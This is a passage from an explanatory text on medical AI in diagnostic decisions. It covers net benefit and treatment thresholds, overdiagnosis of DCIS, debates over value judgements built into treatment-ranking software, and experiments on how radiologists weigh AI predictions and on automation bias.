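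where *n* is the number of patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a wine importer's profit, with t / (1 − t) as the exchange rate. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one serious cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds are then 1 to 9, so missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

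In the earlier screening example of 10,000 people, the program had 90% sensitivity and 93% specificity. Acting on every flag has a net benefit of about +0.004 at a threshold of 2% and −0.002 at 10%. The table multiplies these figures by 10,000, so +40 is as good as finding 40 people with the disease with no false positives. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero at any threshold.

| | Act on flagged people | Act on everyone |
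| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening, t = 2% | +40 | −143 |
| Screening, t = 10% | −23 | −1,044 |
| Specialist clinic, t = 2% | +1,789 | +1,837 |
| Specialist clinic, t = 10% | +1,738 | +1,111 |

In screening, the flag justifies an action with a threshold of 2% but not one with a threshold of 10%. It breaks even at 7.2%, which is its positive predictive value. (The negative figure at 10% is a reason not to act on the whole flagged group. Some people in it will have scores high enough to put them well above 10%.)

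At a threshold of 2%, using the flag in the clinic is slightly worse than doing a biopsy on everyone, because even the "probably normal" patients there have a 2.6% chance of disease.

Net benefit also reflects errors that the AUC misses. Vickers and colleagues point out that if a model's predictions were all ten times too low, a man with a 40% risk of serious prostate cancer would be told it was 4% and might well refuse a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* cites a real comparison of two prostate models, in which the model with the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was the one with calibration problems. A clinic could not choose between them using the AUC or calibration alone.

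### What the scan leaves out

H and B hide a lot of information about the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues break them down into quantities that doctors can look up or ask about:

threshold = v × harm / (M × r)

Here M is the chance that the disease will do serious damage without treatment, *r* is the fraction of that damage that the treatment prevents, and *harm* is the chance that the treatment does serious damage. The last quantity, *v*, is how much the patient minds harm from the treatment compared with harm from the disease, where 1 means equally.

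Suppose a disease seriously damages 40% of untreated patients, and a treatment halves this risk but seriously harms 4% of those who have it. For a patient with a *v* of 1, the threshold is 0.04 / (0.4 × 0.5), or 20%. The threshold is 40% for a patient who takes blood thinners that double the risk of the treatment, and also for one who is otherwise healthy but minds the harm from treatment twice as much as the first patient does. For a patient with a serious heart condition, who may not live long enough for the disease to cause trouble, M might be 10% instead of 40%, which raises the threshold to 80%. If the probability of disease is 30%, only the first patient should have the treatment, though all four could have the same scan.

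Timing is harder to include in the formula, which compares treating now with not treating, because doctors can often wait and look again. In a slow-growing disease, a six-month delay may do little harm and show whether a lesion is changing, but in a stroke, waiting for more certainty harms the patient.

Consent isn't a quantity in the formula at all. A patient whose probability is far above the threshold can still refuse treatment.

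Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance how much a treatment will help or harm a particular patient. This further limit applies to doctors as much as to software. Estimates of benefit and harm have to come from groups of patients in trials, preferably with a model that adjusts them for the patient's own risks.

### When the diagnosis is right and treatment doesn't help

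Overdiagnosis is the detection of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. Unlike in a false positive, the disease is present, and the pathologist confirms it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports estimates for breast screening from about 10% of cancers to more than 50%, depending on how researchers count them.

The best-known example is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill the milk ducts but have not spread into the surrounding tissue. *Trends in Nonsurgical Management for Low-Risk, Hormone Receptor–Positive Ductal Carcinoma In Situ* reports that about 56,500 American women are diagnosed with DCIS each year, that most have surgery, and that 20% to 40% of untreated cases become invasive within ten years. The ASCO Post's *Early Results From a Trial of Active Surveillance for Low-Risk DCIS* similarly reports that about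 four in five cases never become invasive or life-threatening.

No one can identify which women had unnecessary surgery. In *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025) used a computer model to count overdiagnosis as the extra DCIS cases in a screened population compared with an unscreened one, which gives a total but doesn't show which women were overdiagnosed. Overdiagnosis is more likely in older women, according to *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*.

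For a woman with confirmed DCIS, the probability of disease is 100%, so a threshold for that probability is no help. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss a similar problem in patients who have already had a blood clot and may have another. They set *p* to 1 and apply the threshold to M instead, so that treatment is worthwhile when

M > v × harm / r

With the same invented treatment, which halves the damage and harms 4% of patients, M would have to exceed 8% for treatment to do more good than harm. For DCIS, M is the chance that it will become dangerous. A program trained to recognise cancer on mammograms doesn't estimate that chance, however good it is at finding DCIS.

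Several trials have tested whether women with low-risk DCIS can safely put off surgery. ESMO (2025) reports two-year results from COMET, a randomised trial. HealthDay covers interim results from LORD, and *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* describes LORETTA, in which every woman took the drug tamoxifen and none had immediate surgery. The figures are the share of women found to have invasive cancer in the same breast.

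| Trial | Standard treatment | No immediate surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMET, 2 years | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| LORD, interim | 1%, or 9% including cancers found at the first operation | 6% |
| LORETTA, 5-year estimate | No comparison group | 9.8% |

The LORD trial has two figures for standard treatment because surgery sometimes uncovers an invasive cancer that the biopsy missed, and only one figure counts those cancers. The surgery group did much better than the monitored group when they are excluded, but no better when they are included. The trial's safety board advised it to stop recruiting because of the gap between 1% and 6%, while its researchers call the results reassuring.

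LORETTA is less encouraging, since its estimate was above the researchers' preset limit of 7%. COMET's follow-up is also short. Thorat (2025), in *COMETgazing*, notes that in an earlier trial, women who had no further treatment after surgery and developed invasive cancer did so after a median of 4.9 years. The trials give some support for monitoring carefully chosen women for a few years, but they don't yet show what will happen to a 50-year-old by the time she is 70.

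In stroke, detecting a blocked artery does not show whether treatment will help. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, a specialist can sometimes pull it out with a catheter, but this rescues only tissue that is still alive. For example, software might report a 98% probability of a blockage in each of two patients. One arrived early, and removing the clot would raise her chance of living independently from 30% to 50%. The other arrived late, with most of the affected tissue already dead. Removing the clot would raise his chance from 10% to 12%, and the procedure could cause bleeding. A program that predicted outcomes would rate him at higher risk, but he has much less to gain from treatment.

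What the doctor needs is the difference between two predictions for the same patient:

benefit = chance of a good outcome with treatment − chance of a good outcome without it

A developer can use a biopsy result as a label for cancer, but there is no such label for benefit, because each patient either has the treatment or doesn't, and nobody can observe the other outcome. Old hospital records are a poor substitute. Doctors tend to operate on patients who are fit enough to do well, so software trained on the records may attribute to the operation what was due to the patients' good health. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. For DCIS, the records also include very few untreated women.

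### McDougall's argument about built-in values

Some software goes beyond diagnosis and recommends treatment. IBM's Watson for Oncology used information from a cancer patient's record to rank treatment options for the doctor. In 2019, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that systems like this threaten shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together.

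McDougall argued that the best treatment depends on what the patient wants as well as on the medical facts. Ranking treatments requires giving some outcomes more weight than others, and Watson ranked treatments by survival. Some patients would accept a shorter life to avoid months of chemotherapy. For them, the ranking can be wrong even if every prediction behind it is right. McDougall also worried that doctors and patients would take the list for a medical finding and not notice that it contained a value judgement. She thought it was not enough to discuss the patient's wishes after the list had appeared, because those wishes should determine the order.

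Setting a fixed threshold in imaging software involves a smaller judgement of the same kind. A service that lowered Lunit's threshold from 10 to 4.5 would accept many more false alarms to find a few more cancers. Women would differ on whether that trade is worthwhile. Stanford HAI describes a commentary in which the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues object to such one-size-fits-all thresholds and say the patient's own view of the risks should come first.

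Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that McDougall has found a fault in one version of one product. He argues that software can handle far more information than an overworked oncologist, and so is well placed to take each patient's values into account. He also says that Watson only gives advice, and that the doctor and patient still decide. Besides, doctors have always been able to steer patients by how they present the options.

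The distinction between advice and decisions is less convincing when the advice is a ranked list of treatments. Evidence can show that treatment A adds four months on average and causes severe nausea in a third of patients, but ranking it above treatment B also requires a view about how much nausea four months is worth. An oncologist who opens with "I'd recommend surgery" has also ranked the options before asking what the patient wants.

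Di Nucci himself warns that building the patient's values into the software might make its advice opaque and no longer purely medical. That danger is real if the software combines everything into one score, but much smaller if it shows the chance of each outcome under each treatment and applies the patient's weights in a separate step, where she and the doctor can see and change them.

### Could software use the patient's own values?

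Language models have made it easy to change the values behind a recommendation. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was fairly short but had no clear hormone deficiency. They asked it about growth hormone treatment and told it to answer as the boy's doctor, his insurance company or his parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that Isaac Kohane, a co-author of the paper, presented a case to a training programme. The AI's judgement of that case changed with the point of view, although the patient and the facts stayed the same.

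The software's recommendations can reflect a patient's values, as Di Nucci says, but they can just as easily reflect an insurer's, and the patient may not know whose. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that Kohane and others have proposed labels for medical AI that would reveal the values and priorities in each tool. A label would help a hospital choose a product, but adjusting the recommendation for an individual patient would still require someone to ask her what she values.

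Yu and colleagues describe several ways to ask patients how they value a state of health. In the standard gamble, a patient compares living with a health problem for certain with a gamble between normal health and death. The interviewer varies the odds until the patient has no preference. If she would accept at most a 5% risk of death to be rid of a permanently swollen arm, life with the swollen arm has a utility of 0.95 for her. In the time trade-off, she says how many years she would give up to be healthy. If she thinks nine and a half healthy years are as good as ten with the swollen arm, the utility is again 0.95.

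These interviews are slow, and the answers can change with the wording of the question. Researchers therefore often use average values from population surveys, but McDougall's objection applies here too, since a patient's own values may differ from the average. Some patients will also have no clear preference, and the software would need a default threshold for them.

A screening programme may not need to ask every patient whether they want a biopsy. In the screening example, people with a "probably normal" result have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of disease, and hardly anyone would want a biopsy at that risk. The programme could use one fixed threshold and ask only the people it flags. In the specialist clinic, the same label means a 2.6% chance, so a fixed threshold would deny some patients a biopsy they would have chosen. The software there should show the probability, provided that someone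 has calibrated it on the clinic's own patients.

The bigger obstacle to choosing treatment is knowing how much each kind of patient benefits. A trial comparing complication rates of 6% and 4% needs about 3,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that a treatment helps one half of the patients two percentage points more than the other half would take about four times as many, nearly 15,000. Estimating the benefit from only half the patients doubles the variance, and subtracting one half's estimate from the other's doubles it again. Software that tailors treatment to dozens of features in a scan would need data from even more patients, or strong assumptions about which features matter.

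Even with good estimates of benefit, a hospital would need to test whether asking patients about their values improves their care. It could randomly assign clinics to use either a fixed threshold or one based on each patient's answers, then compare missed disease, unnecessary procedures and later health. It should also ask the questions again a few months later, in different words, to see whether patients give the same answers, and ask whether they regret the treatment they chose.

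## How clinicians interpret scores and percentages

A treatment threshold is useful only to a clinician who knows roughly how likely the disease is, and clinicians tend to overestimate that probability even when no AI is involved. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan and colleagues (2021) described four common primary care cases and asked practitioners to estimate the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The patients included a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms and no particular risk factors for breast cancer, and a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain. Trainee doctors, senior doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all overestimated the probability of disease before and after testing.

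*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) found the same in interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul. Their estimates were too high in all six scenarios, and the largest error was for the chance of cervical cancer before any test. A doctor who overestimates the prevalence of a disease will also overestimate its probability after the test, even if her arithmetic is correct.

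Many doctors also leave prevalence out of the calculation. The Istanbul physicians put the probability of disease at 95% in a control question about a hypothetical test. A doctor might reach this figure by treating the test's accuracy as the answer and forgetting that most people a test flags are healthy when the disease is rare.

Even specialists may overestimate the probability of disease. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan* (2024) describes interviews with 25 physicians about a fungal pneumonia that affects people with weak immune systems. They overestimated how common it was by 16 percentage points, and the chance of disease after each of two laboratory tests by 22 and 27 points. The five experts among them also overestimated. After the researchers presented the real figures, the errors shrank to two or three points. This suggests that part of the problem was not knowing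 the numbers, but it doesn't show how long the improvement would last, because the physicians had just heard the answers.

### Counts instead of percentages

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that people, including doctors, solve these problems more often when the same facts are given as counts instead of percentages. The earlier screening example shows why. Of the people screened, 0.6% have the disease, and the software flags 90% of those who have it and 7% of those who don't. To find the chance that a flagged person is ill, a doctor has to combine three percentages that refer to different groups.

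In counts, 60 of 10,000 people have the disease, and the software flags 54 of them along with about 696 healthy people. So 54 of the about 750 flagged people are ill, or about 7 in 100. The counts already include the prevalence, so it is hard to leave out of the calculation.

Changing "7%" to "7 in 100" matters less if somebody has already done the calculation. But it does lead readers to ask "100 of whom?", and a good display would answer that, for example with "7 in 100 women in this programme with a result like this have cancer". A reader can't work that out from a score of 87 alone.

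### An experiment with 227 radiologists

A radiologist has usually looked at the image and formed her own view, so she also has to combine that view with the software's output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how radiologists do this.

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and used chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the patient's clinical history, with AI predictions, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each possible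 finding. The radiologists gave their own probability for each finding with a slider, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

Most of the radiologists never saw the same patient twice, but 68 read the same X-rays with and without AI, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's assessment of a patient changed. For 33 of these radiologists, at least two weeks passed between readings to give them time to forget the first. The other 35 read every X-ray without AI first.

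Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every patient, and counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The main results cover two broad findings, an abnormal opacity in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest.

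The CheXpert software, with an AUC of 0.85, did better than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the software's shrank by 18%, but they were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the software never had, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. When the software was nearly certain that a finding was absent, its prediction helped radiologists. When the prediction fell in the middle of the range, they did worse than without it. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with the predictions, while those who had been confident that a finding was absent did worse.

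### Under-weighting and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for updating a probability. More information can't make such a reader less accurate on average, because she weighs each piece of evidence correctly. If the radiologists became less accurate when they saw some predictions, they must have combined the evidence wrongly or misjudged how good the software was.

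To find out how, the researchers fitted this formula to the radiologists' answers:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the software gives that prediction to patients who have the finding than to patients who don't. For the ideal reader, *b* and *d* are both 1. In the version of the formula that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists kept most of their own opinion and gave the software's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. The researchers call this automation neglect. *b* was also well below *d* in the two other versions they tried.

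Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The software gives a prediction that is six times as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it, based on evidence that is entirely new to her. Her odds should rise to 1.5, a probability of 60%, but with the fitted weights she would say 32%.

Before they started, the radiologists saw 50 example patients and data on the software's accuracy. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

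Agarwal and colleagues point to a second error to explain why some predictions did harm. The radiologists treated the software's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray. Under-weighting can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but by too little, so any decision she changes is one she should have changed.

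For example, suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 60%. The software also gives 60%, because of the same shadow. If its prediction reflects nothing that she missed, she should stay at 60%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives 95%. With the fitted weights, she would reach 74%, because under-weighting the software offsets some of the double counting.

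Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she estimates 40% and the software, using the same X-ray, estimates 30%. Her estimate should probably fall a little. But 30% is three times the usual rate for this finding, so if she treats it as new evidence, she will count it in favour of disease. With the fitted weights, her estimate rises from 40% to 50%. Similarly, when the software's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists' average estimates rose, while the ideal reader's would have fallen.

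Radiologists lowered their estimates when the software was confident that a finding was absent. This counts against a simpler explanation for the upward drift in their estimates, that fear of being sued made them willing to raise a probability but never to lower one. The double-counting model also fitted the data better.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most patients should be diagnosed by the radiologist alone or the software alone, depending on the software's prediction. Few should go to a radiologist who has seen the prediction. This conclusion also accounts for the cost of radiologists' time. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, a radiologist with AI would be the best option for many more patients. Optimally combining the radiologist's and software's judgements could achieve an AUC of 0.88, only slightly above the software's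 0.85.

The experiment may understate how well clinicians can use other products. CheXpert gave a probability without showing where on the X-ray the problem was. A mark on the image would let a radiologist check whether the probability was based on the shadow she had already considered or on something else, so that she doesn't count the same evidence twice.

### Which radiologists gain from AI

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI helps beginners and weaker readers most, using data on 140 radiologists and 15 findings. They measured error as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a radiologist's probability and the expert panel's. With AI, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the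 change ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI predicted which radiologists gained from AI assistance. Radiologists who made more errors on their own did not reliably gain more either.

That last result depends on using separate patients to measure a radiologist's skill and her improvement. A radiologist who happens to misread an X-ray will probably do better on it next time, with or without AI. If researchers use the same patients for both measurements, her bad luck makes her look both weak and greatly helped by AI. Yu and colleagues found that weaker radiologists appeared to gain a lot when the patients were the same, but there was no clear relationship between skill and improvement when the patients were separate.

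The accuracy of the individual prediction mattered more. When the software was within 20 points of the expert panel, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points out, their error rose by about 17 points, although there were only 371 such readings. Predictions that were too low did less harm than predictions too high by the same amount, and radiologists did slightly better with predictions 20 to 40 points too low than with no prediction. Doctors often overestimate the probability of disease, so a low prediction might offset an inflated estimate, but Yu and colleagues caution against inferring a mechanism from these results.

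Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from all 227 radiologists and added a measure of self-knowledge, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and accuracy. For example, a radiologist who is 97% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of seven points. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from AI than others with similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar gaps.

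This makes sense, since a radiologist who knows when she is unsure can better judge when to take advice. But the effects are small. A difference of one standard deviation between radiologists in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in improvement, when average accuracy was about 90%. The result also depends on the analysis. Neither relationship was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists, and the relationship for self-knowledge was not significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration. He used the same readings as the earlier papers, so someone still needs to test the idea on new radiologists.

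### Two years of use in one hospital system

The experiment gave radiologists little time to get used to the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They read over 100,000 scans and agreed with 84% of the program's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Most such scans show no clot, so even a radiologist who ignored the program would agree with most of its negative results.

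The positive results are more informative. The radiologists rejected 30% of them at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but this is an imprecise measure, because missing a clot is not always fatal and wrongly diagnosing one rarely is.

Some radiologists rejected half of the program's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. The effect of a positive result on a patient's care therefore depended partly on which radiologist read the image.

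### A misleading percentage

Unlike the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, who gave the software too little weight, trainees can give it too much. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which studied 20 residents, doctors training to become radiologists. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

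The residents read 15 descriptions of invented breast patients. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had generated the descriptions, and two breast radiologists had checked and edited them. Five patients had benign findings, five had ambiguous findings and five had cancer. Each description included a line reading "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%" and a sentence giving the AI's interpretation.

Every case had two versions. In one, the AI's risk estimate fitted the two radiologists' opinion, and in the other, it was wrong, typically 41 percentage points away from the first figure. Each resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random. The residents gave a BI-RADS category and recommended annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy. They also rated their confidence in the AI's estimate.

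| | Accurate risk figure | Misleading risk figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct management, all residents | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Correct BI-RADS group, all residents | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| Early-stage residents | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Advanced residents | 88.0% | 85.3% |

Nearly all of the decline came from the early-stage residents. Their decline was steepest for patients with cancer, for whom they recommended the right management in 23 of 25 answers when the figure was accurate and 12 of 25 when it was misleading. The advanced residents did about as well with either figure.

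The early-stage residents noticed a problem when the AI's estimate was misleading. Their median confidence in it fell from 4 to 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the advanced residents' fell from 5 to 1. An early-stage resident could therefore be unsure about the estimate and still follow it.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also report that, when the figure was misleading, residents who had chosen the right BI-RADS group still chose the AI's incorrect management in 18 of 93 answers (19.4%). With real patients, those answers would have led to the wrong next step.

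The researchers say that the reverse, a wrong category with the right management, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations, and conclude that the AI influenced management decisions more than judgements about the findings. Their own totals don't support the 4.3%. Residents recommended the right management in 101 of the 150 answers with a misleading figure, and at most 75 of those could have had the right category, so at least 26 answers, or 17%, had the wrong category and the right management. The 19.4% may well be correct, but the claim that management suffered more than categorisation is less certain.

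The study has no group without AI, so the gap between 77.3% accuracy when the AI was right and 45.3% when it was wrong combines the benefit of a right answer with the harm of a wrong one. Early-stage residents might have scored 60% on their own, for example. The AI's interpretation appeared in words next to the percentage, so it is unclear whether the words or the percentage persuaded them. The answers counted as correct were the opinion of two radiologists about fictional patients, so no biopsy could confirm them.

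The residents also had only written descriptions, not images. A doctor who doubts a 12% risk can usually look at the mass on the mammogram again, but the residents could only reread the description, which may have made the figure more persuasive than it would be in a clinic. On the other hand, the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and this may have made the residents more suspicious than they would be of a program that is usually right.

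### More confidence in the same reading

A score can also affect how sure a doctor feels without changing her diagnosis. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten radiology residents in Romania to read mammograms of 223 breasts. Four weeks later, the residents read them again with a program that marked suspicious areas and rated each breast as no findings, low suspicion, medium suspicion or high suspicion. They could also see the category and confidence rating they had given the first time.

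The second time, they changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence went up in 372 readings and down in 57. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70% to 81%, but exact agreement with two expert radiologists barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%.

The program improved some decisions. BI-RADS recommends a biopsy for category 4 or higher. Of the breasts that the experts had placed in that range, residents also placed 82% there, up from 72%. Of the residents' category changes, 131 brought them closer to the experts and 80 took them further away.

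In 325 readings, the resident's confidence changed but the category did not. Residents had to choose a reason for each change. In 271 of these readings (83%), the reason they chose was that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement, and in only 18 it was that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. So the extra confidence seems to have come mostly from the AI's rating rather than from new observations about the breast.

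Agreement from a second reader justifies some extra confidence if that reader makes different mistakes. If dense tissue hides a cancer from both the program and the resident, their agreement should add little confidence. The residents also had tomosynthesis images, which the program did not analyse, so its "no findings" result gave no reassurance about anything visible only on those images.

The reasons call for some caution because the residents had only three to choose from: an overlooked finding, trust in the AI, or "other/unclear". A resident who looked again, saw the same thing and felt surer because the program agreed had no option that described this, and might have chosen trust in the AI. The images were on the screen throughout, and Cîrlig and colleagues did not record whether anyone re-examined them. A second reading can also raise confidence by itself. To separate that effect from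 the program's, half of the residents would have to do the second reading without the program.

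## Automation bias when the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own reading. When the software is wrong, this bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a false alarm, such as recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless speck. An error of omission is missing a cancer because the software didn't mark it. In breast screening, an omission is usually harder to correct, because a normal result ends the process until the next invitation.

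Researchers explain automation bias in several ways. A reader may look closely at the areas the software marks and skim the rest of the image. She may see an abnormality but defer to the software, assuming that it is more likely to be right. Or, if she is busy, she may stop checking the software's output to save effort, because most checks change nothing when the software is nearly always right. Accuracy figures can't distinguish these explanations, because they count a cancer as missed whether the reader never looked at it or saw it and dismissed it.

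Following the software isn't always a bias. Suppose a radiologist is right about 80% of scans and a program about 95%. If she always follows the program, her accuracy on the scans it gets wrong falls from perhaps 80% to zero, but her overall accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. If the program were right only 70% of the time, the same habit would lower her overall accuracy to 70%. So doing worse on the cases that the software gets wrong doesn't prove that a reader trusts it too much. Whether she does depends on how often it is wrong and how much she gains on the other cases.

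### Aviation and early mammography software

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. A pilot who relies on a warning system can respond to a false alarm, or overlook a fault that sets off no alarm. Researchers later found the same tendency in doctors who used decision-support software.

Mammography provided an early large-scale test of computer-aided detection, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) says radiologists have used since the 1990s. Pesapane writes that American hospitals adopted it widely and were paid for using it, but that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. The two best-known studies are Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015), and neither found that it made screening more accurate.

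Pesapane partly blames how radiologists read alongside the software. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) also mentions several studies in which computer-aided detection could make radiologists perform worse. But a lack of benefit can have opposite causes. Readers may have looked less carefully at the parts of the breast that the software left unmarked, or they may have seen so many false marks that they ignored the correct ones too. Distinguishing between these causes requires an experiment in which the researchers know when the software is wrong.

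### Radiologists given the wrong BI-RADS category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

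| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, and their accuracy still fell by more than 33 percentage points when the software suggested the wrong category. When that category was too high, inexperienced readers followed it most, with an average "degree of bias" of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. With real patients, a category that is too high can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

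As in Dusunceli Atman's study of residents, nobody read images without AI, so the 60-point drop in the inexperienced group combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. A more useful baseline is copying every suggestion, which would have given the correct category for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers got about 62% right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The inexperienced readers rejected a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected only a fifth of the wrong ones, so they added more errors than they removed.

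Radiologists might reject obvious errors more easily than small ones, or small errors might do less damage. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a later experiment shifted 30% of a program's suggestions by one category, and radiologists who saw the suggestions first followed them in 36.1% of the altered cases.

### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied false alarms from real software. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Nine radiologists read MRI scans of 20 patients twice, once with the program mdbrain and once without, at least four weeks apart.

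The program had raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans, usually by mistaking a harmless loop or widening of a vessel for an aneurysm. On the other ten, all its marks were correct. Before starting, the readers saw five correctly marked examples that the researchers had chosen to build trust. When using the software, the readers had to look at its marks before the original scan, which may have strengthened its influence.

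The readers rated each part of the arteries from "certainly not present" to "certainly present" and recommended follow-up. Each level of experience had three readers, so each group gave 30 ratings for the false alarms.

| Readers | "Certainly not present", without and with AI | Follow-up MRI recommended, without and with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 19, then 7 | 9, then 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18, then 14 | 7, then 9 |
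| Very experienced | 19, then 19 | 8, then 6 |

Only the inexperienced group's changes were statistically significant. Most of the ratings that rose were for arteries that the same reader had confidently called normal without the software, so the marks also raised suspicion where the reader had none before.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the program and all of them with it. But the researchers had picked scans on which the program missed nothing, so the experiment could not produce an error of omission. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which aneurysm software found between 67% and 100% of aneurysms. Many readers in the study assumed that a commercial product must be very sensitive, and worried little about what it might miss.

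At the 2% prevalence, 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity that Kim and colleagues use, the software would correctly flag 18 of every 1,000 people as having an aneurysm and wrongly flag 162. If inexperienced readers ordered 12 more MRI scans for every 30 false alarms, as they did in the experiment, they would order about 65 extra scans per 1,000 people. The readers would also find four to six more aneurysms, or one for more than every ten extra scans. Some of those aneurysms would never have burst, and treating them has risks.

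All three groups read faster with the software. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds per scan, and the very experienced readers saved 36 seconds per scan without becoming more likely to accept a false alarm. Saving time is therefore not a sure sign of automation bias, although the software missed no aneurysms in this set of scans, so hurried readers had little chance to make a mistake.

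Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, for fear of legal trouble. This would look like automation bias to an observer, but it has a different cause. A radiologist in this position has judged the mark correctly and acts on it anyway, so more training in reading scans wouldn't change the decision.

### A program that was wrong 43% of the time

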